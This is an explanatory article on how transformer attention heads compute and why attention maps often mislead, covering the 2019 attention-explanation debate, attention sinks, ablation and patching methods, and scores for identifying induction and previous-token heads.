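# Attention heads whose attention patterns revealed real mechanisms, from induction to copy suppression

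## What an attention head computes and what its attention pattern shows

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that read a stretch of text and give a probability to every possible next piece of it. An attention head is a unit inside a transformer that copies information from earlier places in the text to the current one. Each head produces a table of weights, its attention pattern, which shows how much it draws on each earlier place. Attention patterns are among the easiest things to inspect inside these models because researchers can display the weights over the words. People have drawn many conclusions from them, often wrong ones, but in a handful of cases a pattern led researchers to a real algorithm. Understanding how those cases differ from the rest requires knowing what a head computes.

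### From tokens to logits

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have used for much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

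*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised describing transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each head and each MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can use different parts of the stream without interfering with each other.

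After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with a stored "unembedding" vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the results to give probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

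Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out as one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. (Real models also rescale the stream just before this step, so the terms are exact only if one treats the rescaling as fixed.)

### Where a head attends and what it writes

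Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head. The head has four matrices of learned weights. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ produce a score for each pair of positions, where $i$ is the current position, $j$ is any position up to and including $i$, and $d$ is the length of the query vector:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

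$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The attention pattern is the table of all the weights $a_{ij}$. The weights for each current position sum to one, so the weight on any token also depends on the scores of the other available tokens, and some tokens must receive weight even when none contains useful information for the head.

The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ then produce what the head adds to the stream:

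$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

The vector $v_j$ is what the head would write if it gave position $j$ all of its attention.

The query and key matrices matter only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two circuits, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified models they studied, which have no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and the QK circuit no longer affects the output. Many current models complicate the score formula by rotating queries and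 keys according to their position in the text, but the QK circuit still determines where the head attends and the OV circuit still determines what it writes.

It follows that an attention pattern is a record of the QK circuit's work alone. The contribution that one attended token makes to the logit of some word $w$, through one head, also needs the OV circuit. With $u_w$ for the word's unembedding vector, it is

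$$a_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot u_w)$$

### A weight of 0.8 that counts for less than a weight of 0.2

Suppose a head attends to only two earlier tokens, a full stop and the name "Mary", with scores of 1.39 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives roughly 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that the unembedding vector for "Mary" is (2, 1).

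| Attended token | Weight | Vector $v_j$ | Dot product with (2, 1) | Contribution to the "Mary" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Mary" | 0.2 | (3, 1) | 7 | 1.4 |

The name receives only a quarter as much attention weight as the full stop, but it supplies more than three quarters of the head's effect. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly conclude that the head mainly responds to punctuation.

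Part of the reason is the length of the vectors. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a starker example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Direction matters too. If the full stop had the long vector (−2, 4), its dot product with (2, 1) would be zero, so it would add nothing to this logit at any weight. If the vector from "Mary" were (−3, −1), the attention pattern would be unchanged, but attention to "Mary" would lower the logit of "Mary" by 1.4.

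Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) observed this in a real model, BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they measured the lengths of these vectors. BERT's heads attended heavily to the special tokens that separate one passage from the next. But the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so this attention added very little to the heads' output.

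Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also took direction into account. They define a token's contribution as its attention weight, times the relative length of its vector, times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the attention layer's whole output. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounts for only 5.5% of the variance in contribution, mainly because the first token is often an attention sink, which takes most of a head's weight whatever its content. Without the first token, attention weight accounts for 44.9% of the variance, and weight and direction together account for 83.4%. The pattern is therefore informative about ordinary tokens but leaves more than half the variance unexplained. The researchers also deleted tokens' vectors inside four models, leaving the sinks alone, and measured the damage to the models' predictions. Of the four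 measures of importance they compared, raw attention weight was the worst guide to which deletions would do damage.

An attention pattern does not show what the head writes, what earlier computation made it attend where it did, or whether anything later in the model uses its output.

### What came before and what comes after

By the middle layers of a model, the residual stream at a position holds much more than the identity of the token there. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head was reading that information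 rather than anything about the word "a" itself, an example of what researchers call composition. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries seems to be part of what drives the head, though probably not all of it.

An attention pattern can look sensible without showing why a head attended where it did. The same model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and some of its heads attend to the earlier "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) object that this hardly explains the completion, because it leaves open why the heads attended to that token rather than another. Their method breaks each attention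 score into products of recognisable features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They found that the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general search for names with a narrower search for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names instead. The method explains individual scores, but not the competition among them that determines the pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by other researchers, also addresses why heads attend where they do, with a method that splits the space of queries and keys into a few readable components.

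Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer head through a four-layer model. It stayed in the residual stream more or less intact through the second layer. Then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote roughly the reverse of it, erasing about 90% of it. Components in the second layer may well have used the information before it was erased, but the calculation in the table above attributes effects on the final logits to this head that it does not have. On a prompt about something in a cupboard, the calculation indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top", and the result was much the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text. Calculating a head's direct contribution is therefore better than reading its attention pattern, but it can also mislead.

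### Changing a head's output to see what happens

The remedy is to intervene: change what a head outputs while the model runs, and measure the effect on the prediction.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. It can show that the model depends on that output, but not how. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They got noisy results with this method.

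Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so it can show whether the head's information about a particular input matters. The result depends heavily on the reference set. They were studying sentences that contain two names, one of them twice. For the reference set, they used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs for the task.

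Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced on a different, chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers save an activation from the Louvre run, insert it into the Colosseum run, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test picks out the parts of the model that process the landmark and ignores those that register, for example, that the text is in English.

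Patching activations from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into a clean one shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would miss both. If the behaviour needs both heads, restoring only one achieves nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result: in an idealised model with redundant components, patching any one of them can flip a decision even though removing any one of them cannot.

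Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the substituted output only to a selected target, such as the logits or the queries of a later head, while the other routes carry the original. It can show that one component affects another directly rather than through a third. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, because a change to one head spreads to everything downstream.

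Each of these procedures measures a head's importance only relative to a chosen replacement value, performance measure and set of reference texts. Researchers often leave those choices implicit, a problem that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) raises in its review of earlier work.

### Four heads whose patterns led somewhere

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's logit. A name-mover head attends to a name in the sentence and raises that name's logit, which is how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John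 gave a drink to" with "Mary". A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and", where the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, making "war" more likely.

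## Why a striking attention map can mislead

Researchers usually display an attention pattern as a heat map, in which darker shading marks the words that receive more weight. By the late 2010s many papers on language processing contained such maps and often treated the darkest words as the reason for a model's output. In 2019 two groups tested that interpretation and a third replied. Their dispute concerned models simpler than the transformer, and it settled less than the papers' titles suggest.

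### The tests of 2019

The models were text classifiers, most of them built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information from each word to the next. These networks read in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer gave each vector a weight and passed the weighted sum to a classifier. Because so little computation separated the weights from the output, it was reasonable to hope that the weights would show which words a classification depended on.

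In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. To test agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the rankings from two other measures, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The first measure, the gradient, is how sharply the output responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, is how much the output changes when the word is deleted.

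| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, model without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
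| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(Ranges cover the two classes in each classification task.) Agreement was weak in the recurrent models and almost absent in the newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

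The last column suggests that attention weights can mislead when a word's vector carries information from other words. In that column's model, each word's vector depends on that word alone, and the attention weights track importance fairly well. In a recurrent model, the vector at "film" may hold information from the whole review, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word "film".

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a trained model's prediction by replacing the weights and keeping the model's vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the model's output was 0.01, close to the negative end of its scale. Another set of weights favoured "was" and gave the same output. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they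 also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. For many texts, the difference was close to the largest their measure allows. Patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in their notes reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, not of the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Some of their models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. In those with recurrent encoders, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in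 more than 85% of documents on each of four datasets. This is probably partly because several sentences in a document can each be enough to classify it. The top sentence did usually matter more than one picked at random, so the weights were a rough guide to importance.

They also removed items one after another, in order of attention weight or of gradient, until the decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models with no such encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found in their model without recurrence.

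### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument based on replacing attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained model and searched for substitutes separately for each text, so no model had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so many different sets of weights unsurprisingly lead to the same output. The existence of a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

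They also argued that one has to define explanation before asking whether attention provides it. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the model computed. Several plausible explanations can coexist, so finding another set of attention weights is no objection to attention as a plausible explanation. It is a more serious objection to attention as a faithful explanation, which is the kind researchers need to discover how a model works.

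Before testing the attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the models needed attention by training versions with every attention weight equal. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset and the newsgroup posts, since attention that makes no difference to a model cannot explain its predictions. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the attention layer helped there.

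They then trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This is a fairer test because one set of parameters has to produce the unusual weights for every text. On IMDb, the second model still scored 0.906, as good as the original, with substantially different attention. But for the same change in predictions, the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

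In their last test, they imposed the attention weights from a trained model on a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent model, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the originals on SST (0.592 against 0.824) and on diabetes (0.503 against 0.753), but they did equally well on a fourth task, distinguishing types of anaemia.

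This test shows that ordinary training directs attention to words that are informative in themselves, but it does not show that the original model's prediction depended on those words. The adversarial IMDb model scored 0.905 with attention weights that hurt the performance of a network that sees one word at a time. It could do so because its recurrent layer had moved information from the informative words to other positions.

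Jain and Wallace's correlations still hold, and so does their warning, which Wiegreffe and Pinter endorsed, against treating a heat map as the one true explanation of a prediction. Serrano and Smith showed that attention weights are unreliable even for ranking the importance of the attention layer's inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are not arbitrary, and that how far they can be trusted varies with the dataset and has to be tested.

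### Which words mattered, and what rule a head follows

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review the literature that grew out of this exchange. They distinguish local explanations, which account for one decision, from global ones, which account for a model's general behavior, and observe that the debate was mainly about local explanations.

The same distinction applies to a single attention head. Someone looking at its pattern may want to know which input words mattered for this prediction, or what rule the head follows, meaning where it will attend and what it will write for any given text. "This head attends to the previous token" is a claim about a rule, and it can be true even if removing the head would leave the model's next prediction unchanged. Conversely, knowing that "waste" mattered in one review is of little help in predicting where the head will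 attend in the next one.

The 2019 experiments mainly test whether attention weights show how important each word is to a prediction. They compare the weights within one text to effects on the output for that text. If other weights would have given the same output, that is evidence against the claim that the weight on "waste" caused the prediction, but not against a claim about where a head attends across thousands of texts. These models also lacked the many interacting heads of a transformer. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model, and warned that multi-headed attention and self-attention might behave differently.

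Bibal and colleagues cite studies of BERT and GPT-2 in which some heads consistently attended to one kind of word, such as the direct object of a verb. The 2019 results do not refute this evidence about the rules heads follow, but a consistent pattern only shows where a head attends. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the dispute helped move researchers from displaying patterns to removing heads and measuring how much worse the model performed. One early study removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little on their own.

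In a transformer, as in the recurrent models, an attention weight on a vector is not necessarily a weight on the word at that position. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended to "a" was reading information about Zambia. A rule such as "attends to articles" would have matched that part of its attention map but misdescribed what the head was computing.

### Why a head attends to a token it does not use

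Attention sinks, which appear on a map as a dark vertical stripe, are a problem for both questions.

The cause seems to lie largely in softmax. A head that responds to something rare, such as an apostrophe, usually has no match in the text, but its weights must still sum to one. Lowering every token's score equally does not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Spreading the weight evenly does not help either, because the head would then write the average of all its value vectors into the residual stream.

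What does work is to put the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. With $h_i$ and $v_j$ as before, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the reason in one line:

$$\lVert h_i\rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

A head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest on tokens whose value vectors have length 5. Its output's length is at most 0.095 + 0.25, or about 0.35, so the head does almost nothing even though its attention is concentrated on one token. Real models behave similarly. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B were on average much shorter than those of other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues had found the same for BERT's separator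 tokens.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model cannot avoid attention sinks on some tasks. In his task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the model gives appreciable weight to an ordinary token at a non-trigger position, the value matrix must map that token to nearly zero, because the output there must be zero. But then the token's content is missing when the trigger arrives and the model needs it for the average. Only the first token, which carries no content in this task, can safely receive the weight. Any one-layer model that solves the task accurately must therefore put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. In deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least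 one layer.

Ran-Milo also showed that the same task needs no sink when softmax is replaced with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not force the weights to sum to one. Experiments on language models gave similar results. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that adding one to the denominator of softmax, so that the weights can sum to less than one, cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Sinks did not appear with sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently.

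A sink does not always mean an idle head, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In one large model, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which left their heads idle. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same substantial vector at every position. The attention maps looked alike in both cases. Setting the sink's value vector to zero did not affect the idle heads, but removing the contribution of the heads with ordinary-length sink vectors changed the model's final representation of the image.

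The reverse mistake is also possible, because a head that spreads its attention over many tokens writes very little if all their value vectors are short. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads they could switch off in 14 language models. On average, they could zero the outputs of more than 12% of heads on a given input and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The best way to find these heads was to compare the length of each head's output vector with those of other heads in its layer. Looking only at attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

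### How GPT-2 small builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out where the stripe comes from in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query a head forms. Writing $k_j$ for the key at position $j$, the score before scaling becomes

$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)\cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q)\cdot k_j + b_Q\cdot k_j$$

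The last term does not depend on the current token, so if it is large for some position, every later token will tend to attend there.

In most of GPT-2's deeper layers, the dot product of the query bias and the first position's key, $b_Q\cdot k_1$, is large. GPT-2 marks word order by adding a learned position vector to each token's vector. The MLP in the first layer turns the vector for position one into a signal with extreme values in three coordinates. The key matrices in those deeper layers then convert these coordinates into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

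The researchers tested each step on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a passage to the first position, in every layer except the first few and the last.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
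| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions one and two | 0.035 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Blank out the first token's own vector, keeping its position | 0.561 |

The last row matters most for reading an attention map, because it shows that removing the identity of the first token made practically no difference. When GPT-2 small processes "When Mary and John went to the store", the heavy attention on "When" is mostly attention to the first position, and would be there whatever word the sentence began with.

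The account is incomplete, since removing the query biases leaves almost half of the sink in place. It is also specific to this type of model. Many other models have no query biases, and some have no position vectors, yet they still develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training produces sinks using whatever components are available.

### How much of a map the sinks take up

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted first-token heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time, though OLMoE 1B-7B has seven billion in total. At the end of training, these heads made up 57.8% of all heads in Pythia 1B, 80.9% in OLMo 1B and 75.8% in OLMoE 1B-7B. None were in the first two layers. In the two OLMo models, they became common long after induction heads had appeared. Once a head became a sink, it remained one, while the set of induction heads kept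 changing during training.

Heads counted in these percentages could still do something useful on ordinary text. Xu compared each head's attention to several possible targets, such as the first token or the previous one, with an even spread over all positions. A head counted as a first-token head if the first token scored highest in this comparison and received more than 30 times the even share, which is only a little over a tenth of the head's attention in Xu's 256-token sequences. Xu also measured attention at a single position, in sequences of mostly random tokens.

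When attention sinks dominate, averages over heads and texts can hide almost everything else. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) compares how Meta's translation model NLLB-200 attends to an English sentence as it translates into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Between 83% and 91% of the attention went to tokens with no content, mainly the end-of-sentence marker, and the attention patterns for the four languages looked nearly identical. After Mutisya and Mugane removed those tokens and rescaled the rest, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its attention rose from 36.7% to 70.7%, and differences between the languages appeared. This filtering makes the remaining weights easier to compare, but the weights alone still don't show how the model uses the tokens it attends to.

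The same head can produce different attention maps on different texts. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Google's Gemma 7B, a head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code from GitHub, but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Whether removing this head's output hurt the model's predictions also depended on the kind of text. Someone who examined the head only on Wikipedia would have concluded that it does nothing.

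## Scoring a pattern on inputs that rule out other readings

In the earlier example about Aunt Sally, some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from the last "Aunt" back to "Sally". Many rules would produce that pattern. A head might attend to whatever followed the current word last time, to any name, to capitalized words, to words that often follow "Aunt" in the training data, or to a token a fixed number of places back. Testing on more ordinary text helps distinguish these rules less than one might expect, because the properties tend to occur together. The word that followed "Aunt" last time is usually a capitalized name that makes sense after "Aunt".

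Researchers separate the rules by giving the model text on which the rules' predictions differ, usually a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. This text has no grammar or meaning and very few neighbouring pairs that the model could have memorised, so it gives little help to a head that relies on any of these. Olsson and colleagues were especially concerned about heads that find and copy earlier tokens that could plausibly come soon. On ordinary text, such a head would often attend to the same token as an induction head, but on random tokens only the repetition makes one continuation more likely than another.

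The tokens still need to be chosen with some care. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shuffled list of common English words can still contain both "blue" and "sky", so one of its experiments averages results over 5,000 shuffles. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) leaves out the most and least frequent 4% of tokens, in case a head responds to frequency.

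### Three scores

Suppose the first copy of the string fills positions 1 to $N$ and the second fills positions $N+1$ to $2N$. As before, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$.

The previous-token score is the average weight on the token one place back. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$P = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, average this over a batch of random sequences, which do not need to repeat.

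The duplicate-token score is the average weight on the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is exactly $N$ places back:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_{N+m,\,m}$$

The induction score, as Bajaj and colleagues define it, is the average weight on the token after that earlier occurrence:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

On a heat map, each rule appears as a diagonal stripe. The duplicate-token and induction stripes are only one position apart and are easy to confuse, even in writing. Doan and colleagues, for example, first describe their score as attention to the token about to come next, which is the induction score, and then as attention to the current token's previous occurrence, which is the duplicate-token score.

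For example, in the sequence A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4. The table gives invented attention weights for the second copy. The weights in bold count towards the induction score.

| Current token | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | A (5) | B (6) | C (7) | D (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| B (6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
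| C (7) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| D (8) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At position 5 the current token is A. It appeared before at position 1, and B followed it at position 2, so the relevant weight is 0.70. The corresponding weights at positions 6 and 7 are 0.60 and 0.80, which gives

$$I = \frac{0.70 + 0.60 + 0.80}{3} = 0.70$$

The last row does not count because the token that followed the first D is the A at position 5, which is already part of the second copy. The duplicate-token score is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04)/4, or about 0.07, and the average weight on the previous token over the same four rows is about 0.04. Of the three rules, only induction describes this head.

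The calculation cannot exclude one other rule, which is to attend a fixed distance back. The induction target is always $N-1$ places back, so a head that always attended that far back would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. In the sequences Bajaj and colleagues used, the head would have to attend exactly 999 places back, which is hard to imagine, but a head that always attends 7 places back is more plausible. Chen and colleagues choose a new $N$ between 8 and 20 for each sequence, which prevents a fixed-distance head from scoring well.

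### How high a score has to be

Olsson and colleagues found that heads' scores form a continuum, although one group of heads clearly stands out from chance. The chance level depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.125 over 8 tokens, but only about 0.004 over 256 tokens. A score of 0.2 is therefore less than twice the chance level in the shorter text and about 50 times the chance level in the longer one.

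Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides attention by a baseline. Each test sequence has 256 tokens, with a random pair A B between stretches of filler and a second A at the end. The selectivity of a head for a target is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. With one target, the baseline is 1/255, so a selectivity of 30 corresponds to a weight of about 0.12, 50 to about 0.20, and 100 to about 0.39.

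No head could exceed 255 on this formula, yet Xu reports a selectivity of 681 for one induction head and about 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. Xu probably divided the target's weight by the average weight that the same head gives to other positions, as Xu does explicitly for one small model. That average approaches zero as a head concentrates on its target, so the ratio can grow without limit. The two formulas differ little near the cut-offs, where a selectivity of 50 corresponds to a weight of about 0.20 on the first and 0.16 on the second. But very large values exaggerate the differences between heads, since an increase in weight from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the second ratio by ten.

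Xu labels a head by its highest selectivity if that is at least 30, as with the first-token heads described earlier. A head counts as part of a model's induction circuit if its selectivity for the induction target is at least 50. The cut-off for the previous-token circuit is 100, because selectivities for the previous token are generally much higher.

The cut-off of 50 came from an experiment on Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads. The model predicted the right token on 3.7% of the test sequences. When Xu zeroed the eight heads with selectivities of at least 100, this fell to 0.1%, and when Xu zeroed all eleven with at least 50, it fell to zero. Xu then tried the cut-off on three larger models:

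- In OLMo 1B, the two heads above 100 already accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy.
- In OLMoE 1B-7B, cut-offs of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads, and zeroing them reduced accuracy to zero.
- In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 accounted for 94%, but reducing accuracy to zero required a cut-off of 10, which took in eleven heads.

A cut-off of 50 is therefore a reasonable convention, though the models do not share a natural boundary. Their accuracy on the task was also low to begin with, between 1.0% and 4.8%, so the percentages describe the loss of a weak ability.

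Labelling a head by its highest score can hide a second role. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. By that rule it would be an attention sink, yet removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. To find the heads for a given task, Xu therefore scores every head on the relevant target, whatever its label. Labels also depend somewhat on where in the text you measure. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 7 of 9 previous-token labels stayed the same at all five positions Xu tried.

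### Estimating the noise

Real heads do not spread their attention evenly, so Xu also measured how high the induction selectivity can be by accident. The method is to replace the true target with a random position and repeat the calculation 500 times for each model. The results form a null distribution, the range of values to expect when the target means nothing. In the study of training described earlier, Xu did this at five points in the training of Pythia 1B:

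| Training step | 99th percentile of the null | Maximum of the null | Best real induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 |

The 99th percentile hardly changes, while the maximum varies a hundredfold. Many heads put most of their attention on one position, and occasionally the random target is that position. One such coincidence can set the maximum, but the 99th percentile changes only if coincidences affect about one value in a hundred. If heads had to score above the maximum, some induction heads would pass at step 20,000 and none would pass at step 80,000.

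But beating the 99th percentile is a weak requirement. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads beat it, compared with about one expected by chance, but only three of those 33 reached a selectivity of 50. Xu recommends a cut-off of 2 for choosing which heads to examine further, and the higher cut-offs for claims about what a head does.

### Other ways of drawing the line

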